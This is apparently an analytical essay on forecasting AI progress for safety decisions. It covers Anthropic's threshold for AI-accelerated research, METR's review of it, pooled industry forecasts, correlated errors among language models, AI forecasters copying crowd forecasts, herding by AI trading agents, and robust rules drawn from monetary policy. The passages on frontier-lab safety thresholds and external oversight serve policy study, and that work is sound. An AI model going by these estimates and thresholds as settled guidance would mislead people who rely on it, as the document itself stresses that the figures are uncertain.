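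1. Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress in overall AI capabilities at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic has observed without such help over at least three generations of models.
2. It must be plausible that the doubling is substantially due to automated research or engineering, and not to other factors such as more staff or computing power. A continuation of the trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

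Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year. If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27-fold, which is three years' worth of improvement in one.

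The condition is partly an estimate even when Anthropic "observes" the doubling, because nobody can observe how fast the company would have progressed without AI. Comparing the present rate with the fastest earlier rate helps, since the earlier rate actually occurred.

Anthropic has revised the definition twice since February. In April it clarified the wording after questions from readers. In July it addressed a harder case, in which AI greatly speeds up progress but other sources of progress slow down by as much. If progress would have halved without AI, and AI doubles it, the overall rate stays the same. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, which is meant to detect the start of rapid self-improvement, because a steady rate suggests that progress will continue at about the same pace.

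This is reasonable if the worry is how fast capabilities are growing now, but it makes the threshold less useful as an early warning. In the example, half the company's progress already depends on AI, and its overall rate of progress could jump if AI's contribution kept growing after the other sources stopped slowing down. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

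The word "expect" should make the rule apply sooner, but Anthropic doesn't specify how soon or how probable the doubling must be. Two people who both think progress has a 60 percent chance of doubling within two years could therefore disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because one counts that as expecting a doubling and the other requires near-certainty about the next month.

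### From the August report to the share offering

Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February, concluded that the risk from automated research was very low. In its review, METR accepted that conclusion but not the argument for it. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey about how well its model could do research. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but was persuaded by evidence that appeared after the model's release. It advised Anthropic to report more leading indicators.

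Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) followed on the 14th. According to *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (Benzinga, 2026), the company disclosed that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to its production software. As mentioned earlier, Anthropic publicly put the speed-up below a factor of 2 in the *Risk Report*. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less conviction, because its best task-based tests had become too easy for its models.

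Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR, whose figure of 1.97 came from this version, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

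The difference between 1.97 and 2 has no bearing on safety and is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. It matters only because Anthropic's policy has a cut-off at 2, just as a one-notch difference in a credit rating matters most at the edge of investment grade. A company that expects scrutiny above a cut-off has an incentive to estimate that it is just below. This doesn't show that Anthropic biased its estimate, and the private text suggests the company was genuinely unsure. But readers of the public version could not tell how close to the cut-off the company thought it was.

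On 5 November, METR published its estimate that progress had roughly doubled and a separate verdict on the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed what METR calls the company's "early warning threshold".

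Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. In its offering document from the same week, quoted by Cotra, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Companies use such documents to warn investors about things that might happen, and they have legal reasons to include more warnings rather than fewer. The sentence is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's researchers expected to cross the threshold within weeks, but it does show that the company no longer considered the possibility remote.

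Cotra went further and said that, on her reading of METR's assessment and the policy, the threshold "has already been crossed". She thought METR's findings matched both of the threshold's conditions.

### Had Anthropic crossed it?

METR's review concerns mid-July, while Cotra was writing about November. Under Anthropic's policy, a doubling that the company only expected would also count. If Anthropic reasonably believed in November that it might imminently cross the threshold, the remaining disagreement with Cotra was largely about what "expect" means.

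Anthropic has good arguments for "not yet". METR's figure of 1.9 compares recent progress with an earlier average, but the policy also requires a comparison with the fastest sustained earlier rate. If the fastest three-generation stretch was 20 percent faster than the average, the figure would fall to about 1.6. According to Brinsa, METR also cautioned that a relatively slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could exaggerate the later increase. The policy also rightly distinguishes doubling progress from doubling researchers' productivity.

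METR and Tadepalli disagree about how much of the acceleration is due to AI, but the policy's condition about causes can be met without settling that. The condition is that a doubling of progress is plausibly due in substantial part to AI, even if AI's contribution would not have doubled progress on its own. METR's judgement is enough to make that plausible. Tadepalli's objection would matter more for whether the trend will continue to accelerate, because computing power for experiments can't keep growing faster indefinitely.

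By November the case for "observe" was still uncertain, but the case for "expect" was strong. METR's and Anthropic's estimates were both close to 2. METR had also looked for bottlenecks and, according to Mowshowitz's summary, found none that would clearly prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis. An early warning rule that waits for a measured value safely above 2 gives little warning. The evidence for July is weaker, and METR's "plausible" seems about right.

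Outsiders can't settle the matter. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine them. Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal." Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and the officer responsible for its policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic made the redactions because the details could help other developers. This is also a safety argument, since publishing the best evidence of acceleration could cause more acceleration.

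Crossing the threshold would have had limited consequences under the present policy. If Anthropic had decided that its models were highly capable, it would have needed a full external review of any significantly redacted Risk Report. Its competitor clauses could also have applied, but only with the required evidence about other companies. METR had already reviewed the section on automated research, but a full review has to cover the whole report. Anthropic recommends much stronger measures for the industry at this threshold, including security against the best-resourced attackers, but it hasn't promised to adopt them alone.

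METR published its review 16 weeks after the date it assessed. If the pace of progress had really doubled, those 16 weeks contained 32 weeks of progress at the old rate. The policy asks external reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report, and the report may describe the situation up to 30 days before publication. Even a review delivered on time can therefore describe a situation that is two months old.

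### Rules that use measurements

Some rules avoid part of the problem because they depend on something that has already happened, so a joint revision of forecasts doesn't change their results. One was Anthropic's former schedule of testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute, though estimating the efficiency of algorithms takes some judgement. Others are OpenAI's test of whether progress has been five times as fast for several months and Google DeepMind's test of whether AI has already accelerated progress. Any rule that applies when a developer releases a model is also of this kind.

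In the timing example, a developer that starts building safeguards only when it measures the dangerous ability finishes them 9 months late, twice as late as the developer with the bad forecast. A measured rule works only if the developer then holds the model back, or sets the trigger well before the danger. OpenAI's test is an extreme case of this delay. At five times the 2024 pace, three months bring as much progress as 15 months at the 2024 pace, so a developer that waited for this indicator would learn of the acceleration after much of it had happened. For this reason, OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one.

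Measurements also fail when models become too capable for the tests. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, and that the advance was "roughly on-trend". But that judgement relied partly on background trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

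The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's test suite would take a person 16 hours or longer. If a model's true success rate on such tasks is 50 percent, chance alone typically moves its score on five of them by 22 percentage points. METR therefore stopped giving precise estimates in this range. Without precise measurements, evaluators have to rely on trends, surveys and judgement, the forecasts that the measurements were meant to replace.

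It also matters which models a safety framework measures. Mowshowitz argues that the data on public models alone could be read as showing one jump in early 2026 and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. In his view, the data on internal models ruled out that reading. A rule based on released models would have avoided the forecasters' shared error but still missed the acceleration.

### The EU's pooled forecast

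The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, explicitly requires developers to forecast. Under Measure 1.1(2)(c) of its safety and security chapter, they must estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest risk tier that any of their models has reached, and explain their assumptions and uncertainties. They may give ranges or probability distributions, and may use "aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates" produced with other developers.

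In March 2026 the code's taskforce discussed a joint version of this, an anonymised industry forecast once or twice a year. Developers know things about their unreleased models that outside forecasters do not, and the Anthropic case shows how valuable that knowledge could be. In August the company's private estimate of its acceleration was far above what Greenblatt had expected for the year. An anonymous survey could have included that estimate without revealing the evidence that Anthropic considered sensitive.

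The danger is that every developer then plans around the same number. Suppose five developers forecast when models will reach a dangerous ability. Their forecasts are right on average, with normally distributed errors that are typically 6 months, and the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Each developer leaves a margin of 6 months, so its safeguards are late if the ability arrives more than 6 months before its forecast. Averaging the five forecasts reduces the typical error to 4.6 months. The probabilities are:

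| | Each developer uses its own forecast | All use the average |
|---|---|---|
| One particular developer is late | 16% | 10% |
| At least one of the five is late | 41% | 10% |
| All five are late | 1.5% | 10% |

Pooling makes each developer safer but makes a failure of all five more than six times as likely. Which effect matters more depends on the danger. If criminals need only one unprotected model, pooling helps, because it cuts by three-quarters the chance that at least one developer is late. Pooling does harm if safety depends on at least one developer being ready, as it may when developers compete for the same outside evaluators and security specialists, or when a government needs a working safeguard to copy.

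Averaging also helps less if the developers' errors are more alike. With a correlation of 0.8, it reduces the typical error only from 6 months to 5.5. The errors could easily be that correlated if developers all look at METR's trend and at one another's releases. A regular industry forecast might increase the correlation further, because each company would see the last result before giving its next answer. The companies producing the forecast would then be prone to rely too heavily on public estimates when others do the same.

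A single published figure could also hide the most useful answer. If five developers expect the ability in 24, 22, 20, 20 and 8 months, the median is 20 months. The developer that answered 8 may be pessimistic, or it may have a model that the others haven't seen. Because the answers are anonymous, nobody can ask which, though the developer might not have answered honestly if it had been named.

An annual forecast can be a year old before a new one replaces it, and publishing twice a year would halve that maximum age. In the timing example, a 3-month lag used up the whole margin. A pooled forecast is still a useful check on each developer's own estimate, particularly if the AI Office publishes all the answers instead of only their average. If developers replaced their own forecasts with the pooled one, they would lose most of the independent information the survey had collected.

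## AI systems that rely on shared estimates

Developers, funds and governments can now ask AI systems for forecasts. If a pension fund asks a language model whether a company's bonds are safe, the model may read the company's credit rating, the price of its bonds and analysts' forecasts of its earnings, so its answer can reflect any lag or shared error in them. If a thousand other funds ask the same model, they all depend on it as they would on a rating agency, but the model also depends on the rating agencies.

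### How a better tool can lead to worse decisions

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry is that they will all fail together when conditions change. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can also lower the average quality of decisions in normal times, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces.

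Suppose two firms each want to hire one person, and one applicant is far better than the rest. The firms choose in random order. Each firm's own reviewers have a 60 percent chance of recognising her, independently of anyone else. An algorithm available to both firms has an 80 percent chance. Whoever fails to recognise her ranks her near the bottom. A firm's chance of hiring her is then:

| | Other firm uses its own reviewers | Other firm uses the algorithm |
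|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own reviewers | 42% | 36% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 56% | 40% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Their chances of finding the candidate then fall from 42 to 40 percent, because the firm that chooses second has the same ranking as the first and misses her if the first did. With separate reviewers, the second firm can still find her after the first has missed her.

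The loss occurs only if the algorithm is moderately better than the reviewers. If its chance of recognising her were above 84 percent, both firms would gain from sharing it. Below 75 percent, a firm whose rival used the algorithm would do better to keep its own reviewers.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a more general result. Under two conditions, which many standard models of ranking meet, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the human reviewers and that both firms will adopt, even though this leaves them jointly worse off. The first condition is that a fresh, equally accurate ranking finds a better second hire than the next name on the shared list. The second is that a firm choosing second does better if its rival's ranking is less accurate. The loss in their numerical examples is small, about 4 percent in a case with two firms and 0.2 percent in a case with three. In one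 common model, sharing an algorithm has no effect. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

Competition can also limit monoculture. If ten firms used the algorithm in the example above, each would have an 8 percent chance of hiring the best applicant. A firm that went back to its own reviewers would have a 17 percent chance, because it would have no rival for her whenever the algorithm failed to select her. Investors have a similar reason to look for what others have overlooked. A pension fund manager whose clients compare results with those of other funds has much less reason to do so, because being wrong along with everyone else does the manager little harm.

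### Different models, similar mistakes

Users could avoid monoculture by choosing different models, but only if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same answer on questions both got wrong.

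| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models guessed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. On Helm, the paper's regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will share 60 percent of their wrong answers. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, it predicts 74 percent. Users who each pick the best model from a different company may therefore get less variety than they expect.

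Part of this agreement may come from the questions. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and if the answer key is wrong, models that give the right answer appear to share a mistake. Models can also favour particular answer letters. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, studied 24 models and found that, after accounting for overall skill, a preference among letters explained most of the pattern in which questions each model got right. But that preference depended on one small model, so it probably can't explain agreement among hundreds of models.

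*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough estimates of quantities and found correlations of 0.37 to 0.60 between the errors of different models, depending on the data set. By the formula for the effective number of estimates, even an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to only 1.7 to 2.7 independent ones. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of the correlation between models. Asking one model repeatedly helped even less, because the correlations between its own errors were 0.73 to 0.91.

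Shared errors also limit how accurate a vote among models can be. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. On 98.4 percent of questions, at least one model was right, but it was not possible to tell which one from the votes alone.

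Less is known about forecasts, whose correct answers aren't available until later. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of 568 events on the prediction platform Metaculus, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Taken at face value, this makes the three models equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters. But Spiro calculates the error by subtracting the outcome, 0 or 1, from the forecast, so an outcome that nobody could have foreseen counts as a shared error. Even two forecasters who correctly gave each event a 70 percent chance would have errors with a correlation of 1.

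It is more telling that all three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The Metaculus crowd's errors had followed a similar pattern across subjects before ChatGPT existed, which suggests that the models learned the pattern from people. The comparison covers only five subject categories, so it is weak evidence. If the models did learn the pattern from people, a person who checks a forecast against an AI system may find their own bias confirmed.

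Firms can still benefit from using models that make similar errors if those models are accurate enough. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs, then simulated a market in which firms hired according to those ratings. Firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's argument predicts. They did best when they used the latest models from different companies. Those models agreed with one another more than a random selection did, but their accuracy outweighed the lost variety.

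When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 percent if the firms had picked applicants at random. Some of the applicants without interviews were surely unsuitable for the job. But in the simulated market, where each firm could hire only one person, applicants who found a job were more likely to get one they wanted if all the firms used the same model. This was because the applicants it favoured could choose among several offers.

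### Forecasts built on the crowd's forecasts

AI forecasters rely heavily on human forecasts when they have access to them. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, takes half its questions from prediction markets and similar platforms. In one version of the test, the prompt includes the crowd's forecast, usually from ten days earlier. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reports that several models copied that forecast. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the crowd's and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

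Without the crowd's forecast, the benchmark's standard models were hardly better than chance on these questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared their scores on an index where 100 is perfect and 50 is the score for always answering 50 percent. The models scored 51.5 on their own and 68.1 when they had the crowd's forecast. Copying that forecast unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' adjustments made it slightly worse on average. These models could not search for news, and a system that can search would depend on the crowd less than these figures suggest.

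Better systems add a little to the crowd's forecast. Dominus tested 527 entries, including many variants and outside submissions, and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the crowd's forecast and none was demonstrably more accurate. An AI system called Cassi and the median of a group of superforecasters came closest to beating it. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, describes the crowd's forecast as the most powerful single input for market questions. All the leading systems in his comparison used it, and on those questions none beat it by more than chance could explain. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that prices in heavily traded markets were more accurate than its AI system, but that a combination giving the system about a third of the weight beat both, so the system's forecasts must have contained some information that the prices lacked.

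An AI system that copies a crowd's forecasts also copies their lag. In Dominus's data, the ten-day-old forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.0843, compared with 0.0767 for the crowd's forecasts on the day the models had to answer. A system that copied the older forecasts would have about 10 percent more squared error than the current crowd while appearing to agree with it.

The lag could grow if the crowd began to rely on the AI in return. Suppose an AI system gives 90 percent of the weight to a market price and 10 percent to its own reading of the news. Traders give 80 percent to the system's last forecast and 20 percent to their own reading. The price and the forecast both start at 20 percent. Then news arrives that makes 60 percent the right figure, and everyone reads it correctly:

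price = 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 28

AI forecast = 0.9 × 28 + 0.1 × 60 = 31.2

The forecast is 39.3 after the next round and 45.1 after the third. Each round closes 28 percent of the remaining gap, so the pair behaves like a slow forecaster with an updating rate of 0.28, even though neither side misread or ignored anything. The price and the forecast stay within about 3 points of each other, and an observer could easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. Unlike a performative prediction, which changes the event it predicts, the AI forecast here changes only another estimate.

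A liquid market would probably break this loop, because a trader who trusted the news could buy something worth 60 for 28. Crowds of forecasters who don't bet money and analysts who publish earnings estimates have less reason to correct one another.

There is little evidence on whether such loops exist. Spiro looked at 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards what the models would later predict, but no more than one would expect from both moving towards the truth. The test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also measured the forecasts of unusually skilled forecasters a few months after the launch, so it is weak evidence of how people use AI forecasts now.

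### Do AI traders herd?

Financial regulators have warned for several years that AI could make markets move together. Axios' *How artificial intelligence could upend global financial stability* (2023) quoted Bank of England staff who worried that nobody could predict how trades directed by opaque models would affect markets. Finadium's *FSB calls for review of existing regs as AI adoption accelerates* reports that the Financial Stability Board (FSB) listed market correlations among the main vulnerabilities that AI could worsen. The FSB later warned that reliance on the same models and hardware could lead to "herd-like behaviour", according to Sharecafe's *Global Regulators Increase Scrutiny of AI Risks*. The FSB has since published 12 sound practices for financial institutions that adopt AI.

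These warnings describe what could happen, and the best-known experiment is evidence against them. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve study, repeated classic laboratory experiments on herding with language models in place of people. The models relied mainly on their private information and followed market trends less than people did. Hansen and Lee conclude that AI-powered investment advice could lead to fewer bubbles. Liu, in *AI and Financial Stability*, a discussion of the paper, notes that its hypotheses allow for AI to increase or reduce herding, and to make markets more or less stable.

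The result depends on the agents' goals. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* also reports that explicitly guiding the agents to maximise profit could lead them to herd when herding was the best choice. Copying others can be profitable, as in an informational cascade, so an agent that gets better at making money for its owner may herd more.

Other experiments give mixed results:

- In a simulated stock market, *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) gave some agents a tendency to herd and tested whether they switched to the majority's trading style on weaker evidence. Agents based on one of the four models did so, with a p-value of 0.04. If none of the models had any such effect, there would still be a nearly one in five chance of at least one result below 0.05.
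- *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) studied agents that traded 12 crypto tokens with real money, all using the same model. They did herd, but 93 percent of trades took place in five-minute periods when agents were both buying and selling the same token. Using one model did not put them all on the same side of the market, presumably because their owners had given them different strategies.
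- *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, cites a study called Fin-Bias in which models copied analysts' ratings included in their prompts. It also cites simulated markets in which agents with similar prompts behaved alike.

Models may treat a rating differently from a price trend. A rating, like the crowd forecast that GPT-4.5 copied, looks like an expert's answer to the question, whereas a trend only shows what others have done. If models do treat the two differently, AI agents could resist following other traders but still act together whenever an agency changes a rating.

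Hansen and Lee's finding also doesn't address the regulators' main concern about shared models. In a herding experiment, each participant receives separate private information, so relying on it keeps their decisions independent. Real agents that use the same model and read the same news have little private information, so they can make the same mistake without copying one another. The finding is good evidence against assuming that AI agents imitate one another more than people do, but it is not evidence that their errors are independent.

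Herding is a separate problem in groups of agents that see one another's answers. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) points out that social influence can start a cascade only if the agents' choices also feed back into the signal that later agents see. Whether the group then corrects itself depends on how strongly the agents weigh that signal against their own judgement. *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026) cites an experiment in which changing a group's structure controlled herding better than instructions in the prompt did.

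Nobody yet knows which of these effects dominates in practice. Economists have standard measures of herding, but *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study applying them to live trading by AI agents.

### The lag from a training cut-off

A language model is trained on text collected up to a certain date, its training cut-off, and has no later information unless someone supplies it. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) therefore compared models' forecasts with market prices from each model's cut-off date, as well as with final prices, which reflect later news.

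A model that gets no new information doesn't update its estimates, so its lag grows by a month every month until its developer replaces it. Suppose a model's training data end in January, and it is released in June and replaced in December. Its lag is 5 months at release and 11 months when it is replaced. Suppose also that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If someone asks the model for that length and it repeats the figure from its training data, its answer will be about half the true value in June and about a fifth in December.

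Searching for recent information can close much of this gap. *Hindcast* (2026) replayed old prediction markets and gave models access to an archive of earlier discussion. This raised the typical model's accuracy by 14 percentage points where the archive covered the subject well, but made little difference where it had nothing relevant. Search helps least with developments that nobody has written about, such as progress inside AI companies. It can also create a new shared error if many agents find the same few pages.

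Models plausibly understate recent AI progress for this reason, but good evidence is lacking. A model can extrapolate a trend beyond its cut-off, and may have learned from optimistic predictions. In Spiro's data, the models overestimated the chance of technology events by 25 percentage points, but this comes from only 24 questions, and the category is broader than AI.

Replacing a model can cause a joint revision even if the world has changed only gradually. In the example above, suppose the new model's training data end in July. Its lag in December is 5 months instead of 11, so its answer about task length is 2.4 times the old one. Everyone who uses the service without search gets the higher figure on the same day.

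## How to build a rule that survives a joint revision

The simplest remedy would be to stop using forecasts. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Forecasts lag behind events.
2. Forecasters share errors, so asking more of them helps little.
3. People can measure the quantity that matters.

Rules should therefore use measurements instead.

The evidence indicates that consensus forecasts lag, but measurements lag too. METR published its review of Anthropic's July models 16 weeks after the date it assessed, so a forecast with a three-month lag can be more up to date than a measurement. Forecasters share errors, but so do people who rely on the same test. A flaw in METR's tasks would affect both a rule based on its measurements and the forecasts built on them.

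The claim about measurement is the weakest of the three. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers can easily measure the computing power used in training, but that better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less of it. Capabilities are more closely related to the danger but harder to measure, and the risk itself, meaning the probability and size of the harm, is harder still. Aviation regulators can limit the probability of a catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records and understand how aircraft fail, whereas AI developers lack both the records and that understanding of their own systems.

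Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would hold only if there were still time to act after the measurement. The Frontier Model Forum notes that severe chemical, biological and cyber risks may take "significant resources and lead-time" to address. A developer that waits for a measurement must therefore either hold its model back or set the measured trigger lower. METR's template sets it lower, by placing early thresholds well below the scores of human experts. But deciding how much lower requires a forecast of how fast the developer's models will improve.

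Forecasts are therefore good enough for deciding when to start preparing, since starting at the wrong time mostly costs money. The decision to release a model should depend on measurements, because a mistaken release may be irreversible.

### How early to start

The section on safety frameworks gave the delay as T − (F − L)/k, where F is the forecast, L its lag and T the lead time. k is how much faster progress runs than the forecast assumes. Setting the delay to zero gives the forecast at which a developer should start:

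F = kT + L

With a 9-month lead time, a 3-month lag and k = 2, the developer should start when the forecast shows 21 months remaining. Three months' worth of progress has already happened during the lag, and the other 18 months' worth takes 9 months at the doubled pace. In the earlier example, the developer started when the forecast showed 12 months and finished 4.5 months late. If the pace had already doubled when the forecast was last accurate, 6 months' worth of progress would have happened during the lag, and the margin would have to be k(T + L), or 24 months.

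The margin doesn't help much if one revision moves the forecast from outside it to well inside it. In August 2026, Kokotajlo expected a Superhuman AI Researcher at the end of 2028, about 28 months away. A developer using his date and a 21-month margin would not have started. In November he thought it would probably arrive in 2027, so at most 14 months remained. The developer would have started then and finished in August 2027. With k = 3 the margin is 30 months, so the developer would have started in August 2026 and finished in May 2027.

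### What a false alarm costs

If the pace doesn't change, a developer that starts at 21 months has its safeguards ready after 9 months, but the ability arrives after 18, so the safeguards sit idle for 9 months. In general they sit idle for (k − 1)T months, which is 18 months when k = 3. During that time the developer pays to maintain them, and they may become outdated.

To choose k, let c be the cost of having safeguards ready one month early, h the cost of having them one month late, and p the chance of being late. Starting a month sooner saves h if the developer would have been late and costs c if it would have been early. It is therefore worth starting sooner until ph = (1 − p)c, which gives

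p = c/(c + h)

The developer is late if progress runs more than k times as fast as the forecast assumes, so k should be the pace that progress has a chance p of exceeding. Suppose the developer sees a 50 percent chance of a pace above 1.25, a 20 percent chance of one above 2 and a 5 percent chance of one above 3. The margins are then:

| Cost of a month late, compared with a month early | Acceptable chance of being late | k | Start when the forecast says |
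|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 1.25 | 14 months |
| 4 times as high | 20% | 2 | 21 months |
| 19 times as high | 5% | 3 | 30 months |

Humanitarian organisations already make decisions like this in forecast-based financing, where they release money for agreed actions once the forecast probability of an extreme event, such as a flood, reaches a set level. The Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre accepts that this sometimes means acting in vain, but designs the system so that, over time, failing to act would do more harm.

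Thompson and Gibbins (2026), who surveyed and interviewed practitioners in this field, distinguish the uncertainty that forecasters can quantify from possible errors in the forecasting model. The table covers only quantified uncertainty. If every forecaster relies on the same flawed benchmark, their stated probabilities are wrong too, and k should be higher than those probabilities imply.

A developer can also spend less on false alarms by taking inexpensive steps first, such as designing the safeguards and reserving suppliers, and by deciding in advance when to stop if the danger recedes. PreventionWeb's *Well-designed triggers support decision-making for anticipatory action* describes a database of humanitarian triggers that records such stop mechanisms alongside lead times.

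### Interest-rate rules that need fewer estimates

The best-studied redesign of this kind comes from monetary policy, where poor estimates misled central banks in the 1970s. *Robust Monetary Policy Rules with Unknown Natural Rates* (Orphanides and Williams, 2002) starts from a version of the Taylor rule that needs estimates of the natural rate of unemployment, at which inflation is stable, and the natural rate of interest, the inflation-adjusted rate that keeps unemployment at that level. Economists can't observe either rate, even in hindsight. Later estimates of the 1980 natural rate of unemployment ranged from 6.2 to 9.8 percent.

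A difference rule avoids both estimates by changing the interest rate in response to inflation and to changes in unemployment:

interest rate = last quarter's rate + 0.35 × (inflation − target) − 5.96 × (change in unemployment)

Suppose last quarter's interest rate was 5 percent, inflation is 3 percent, the target is 2 percent and unemployment has risen by 0.1 points. The new interest rate is 5 + 0.35 − 0.60, or about 4.75 percent. The result would be the same even if every economist revised their estimates of the natural rates.

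Orphanides and Williams tested several rules in a model of the US economy. They scored each rule by how much inflation, unemployment and interest rates varied, with lower scores better. They took the typical size of errors in estimates of the two natural rates from history, then doubled and tripled it.

| Rule | No errors | Typical errors | Double | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Taylor rule | 1.84 | 3.73 | 8.85 | 17.18 |
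| Flexible rule designed for perfect estimates | 1.23 | 4.71 | 15.16 | 32.58 |
| Flexible rule designed for typical errors | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 1.71 |
| Difference rule | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.46 |

If the estimates are perfect, the difference rule scores 19 percent worse than the best rule. With typical errors, the rule designed for perfect estimates scores more than three times as badly as the difference rule. A central bank can get most of this protection without ignoring the estimates completely. The flexible rule designed for typical errors gives them little weight, and it beats the difference rule until errors are about 1.5 times their typical size.

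Underestimating the errors also does more harm than overestimating them. Orphanides and Williams considered a central bank that thinks the errors could be anywhere from zero to twice their typical size. The best rule for that bank is closer to the one designed for errors twice the typical size than to the one designed for typical errors. A developer unsure how far to trust a forecast has a similar reason to choose k above its best guess.

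The result depends on how people form expectations. In a model where they mostly look at the past, and with no errors in the estimates, the difference rule scored 5.13 and the rule designed for perfect estimates scored 2.19 (lower is better). The difference rule did better only when errors were triple their typical size, and then only slightly. Jonathan Parker, in a comment published with the paper, doubted that the models were different enough to show that the rule was robust, and argued that economists could estimate the natural rates better. But Levin, Wieland and Williams (1998), in *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules Under Model Uncertainty*, had found that rules of this type performed well across four models.

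Even a poor estimate of the right interest rate can help policymakers decide when to stop raising rates. A difference rule keeps raising rates as long as inflation is above target and unemployment is falling. Janet Yellen, who had helped set US interest rates in the 1990s, worried that such a rule would overshoot, because a rise takes a long time to affect the economy. She had seen colleagues reason along the lines of this rule in 1994–95, and took reassurance from the Taylor rule, which indicated that a rate of around 6 percent was about right.

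The Federal Reserve still consults a difference rule but doesn't strictly follow any single rule. Its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) notes that difference rules often make employment and inflation more volatile than the Taylor rule does.

An AI developer could use a similar rule to increase spending on safeguards whenever its models' measured abilities rise, without estimating how far away the danger is. A central bank that sets the wrong interest rate sees inflation drift and can correct its mistake, but a developer may discover that a safeguard is missing only when someone has done serious harm. Difference rules are therefore better suited to budgets and testing schedules than to decisions about releasing a model.

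### Graded responses, fast revisions and expiry dates

A graded response replaces one large action with several smaller ones. For example, a fund could sell a downgraded bond over a year instead of within a month. The interest-rate results support weaker responses to unreliable estimates, and selling slowly gives buyers time to appear. But if the downgrade is right, the fund holds the bond for longer. A graded rule is also harder for clients to check, and some safeguards are of little use until they are complete. If an estimate jumps past every stage at once, grading helps only if the early stages came early enough for the developer to have completed them.

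Fast revisions can serve as a warning because consensus forecasts tend to keep moving in the same direction. But acting on speed alone risks the overshooting that worried Yellen, and this pattern is least reliable after large revisions. A fast revision is a better reason to run new tests than to assume the trend will continue.

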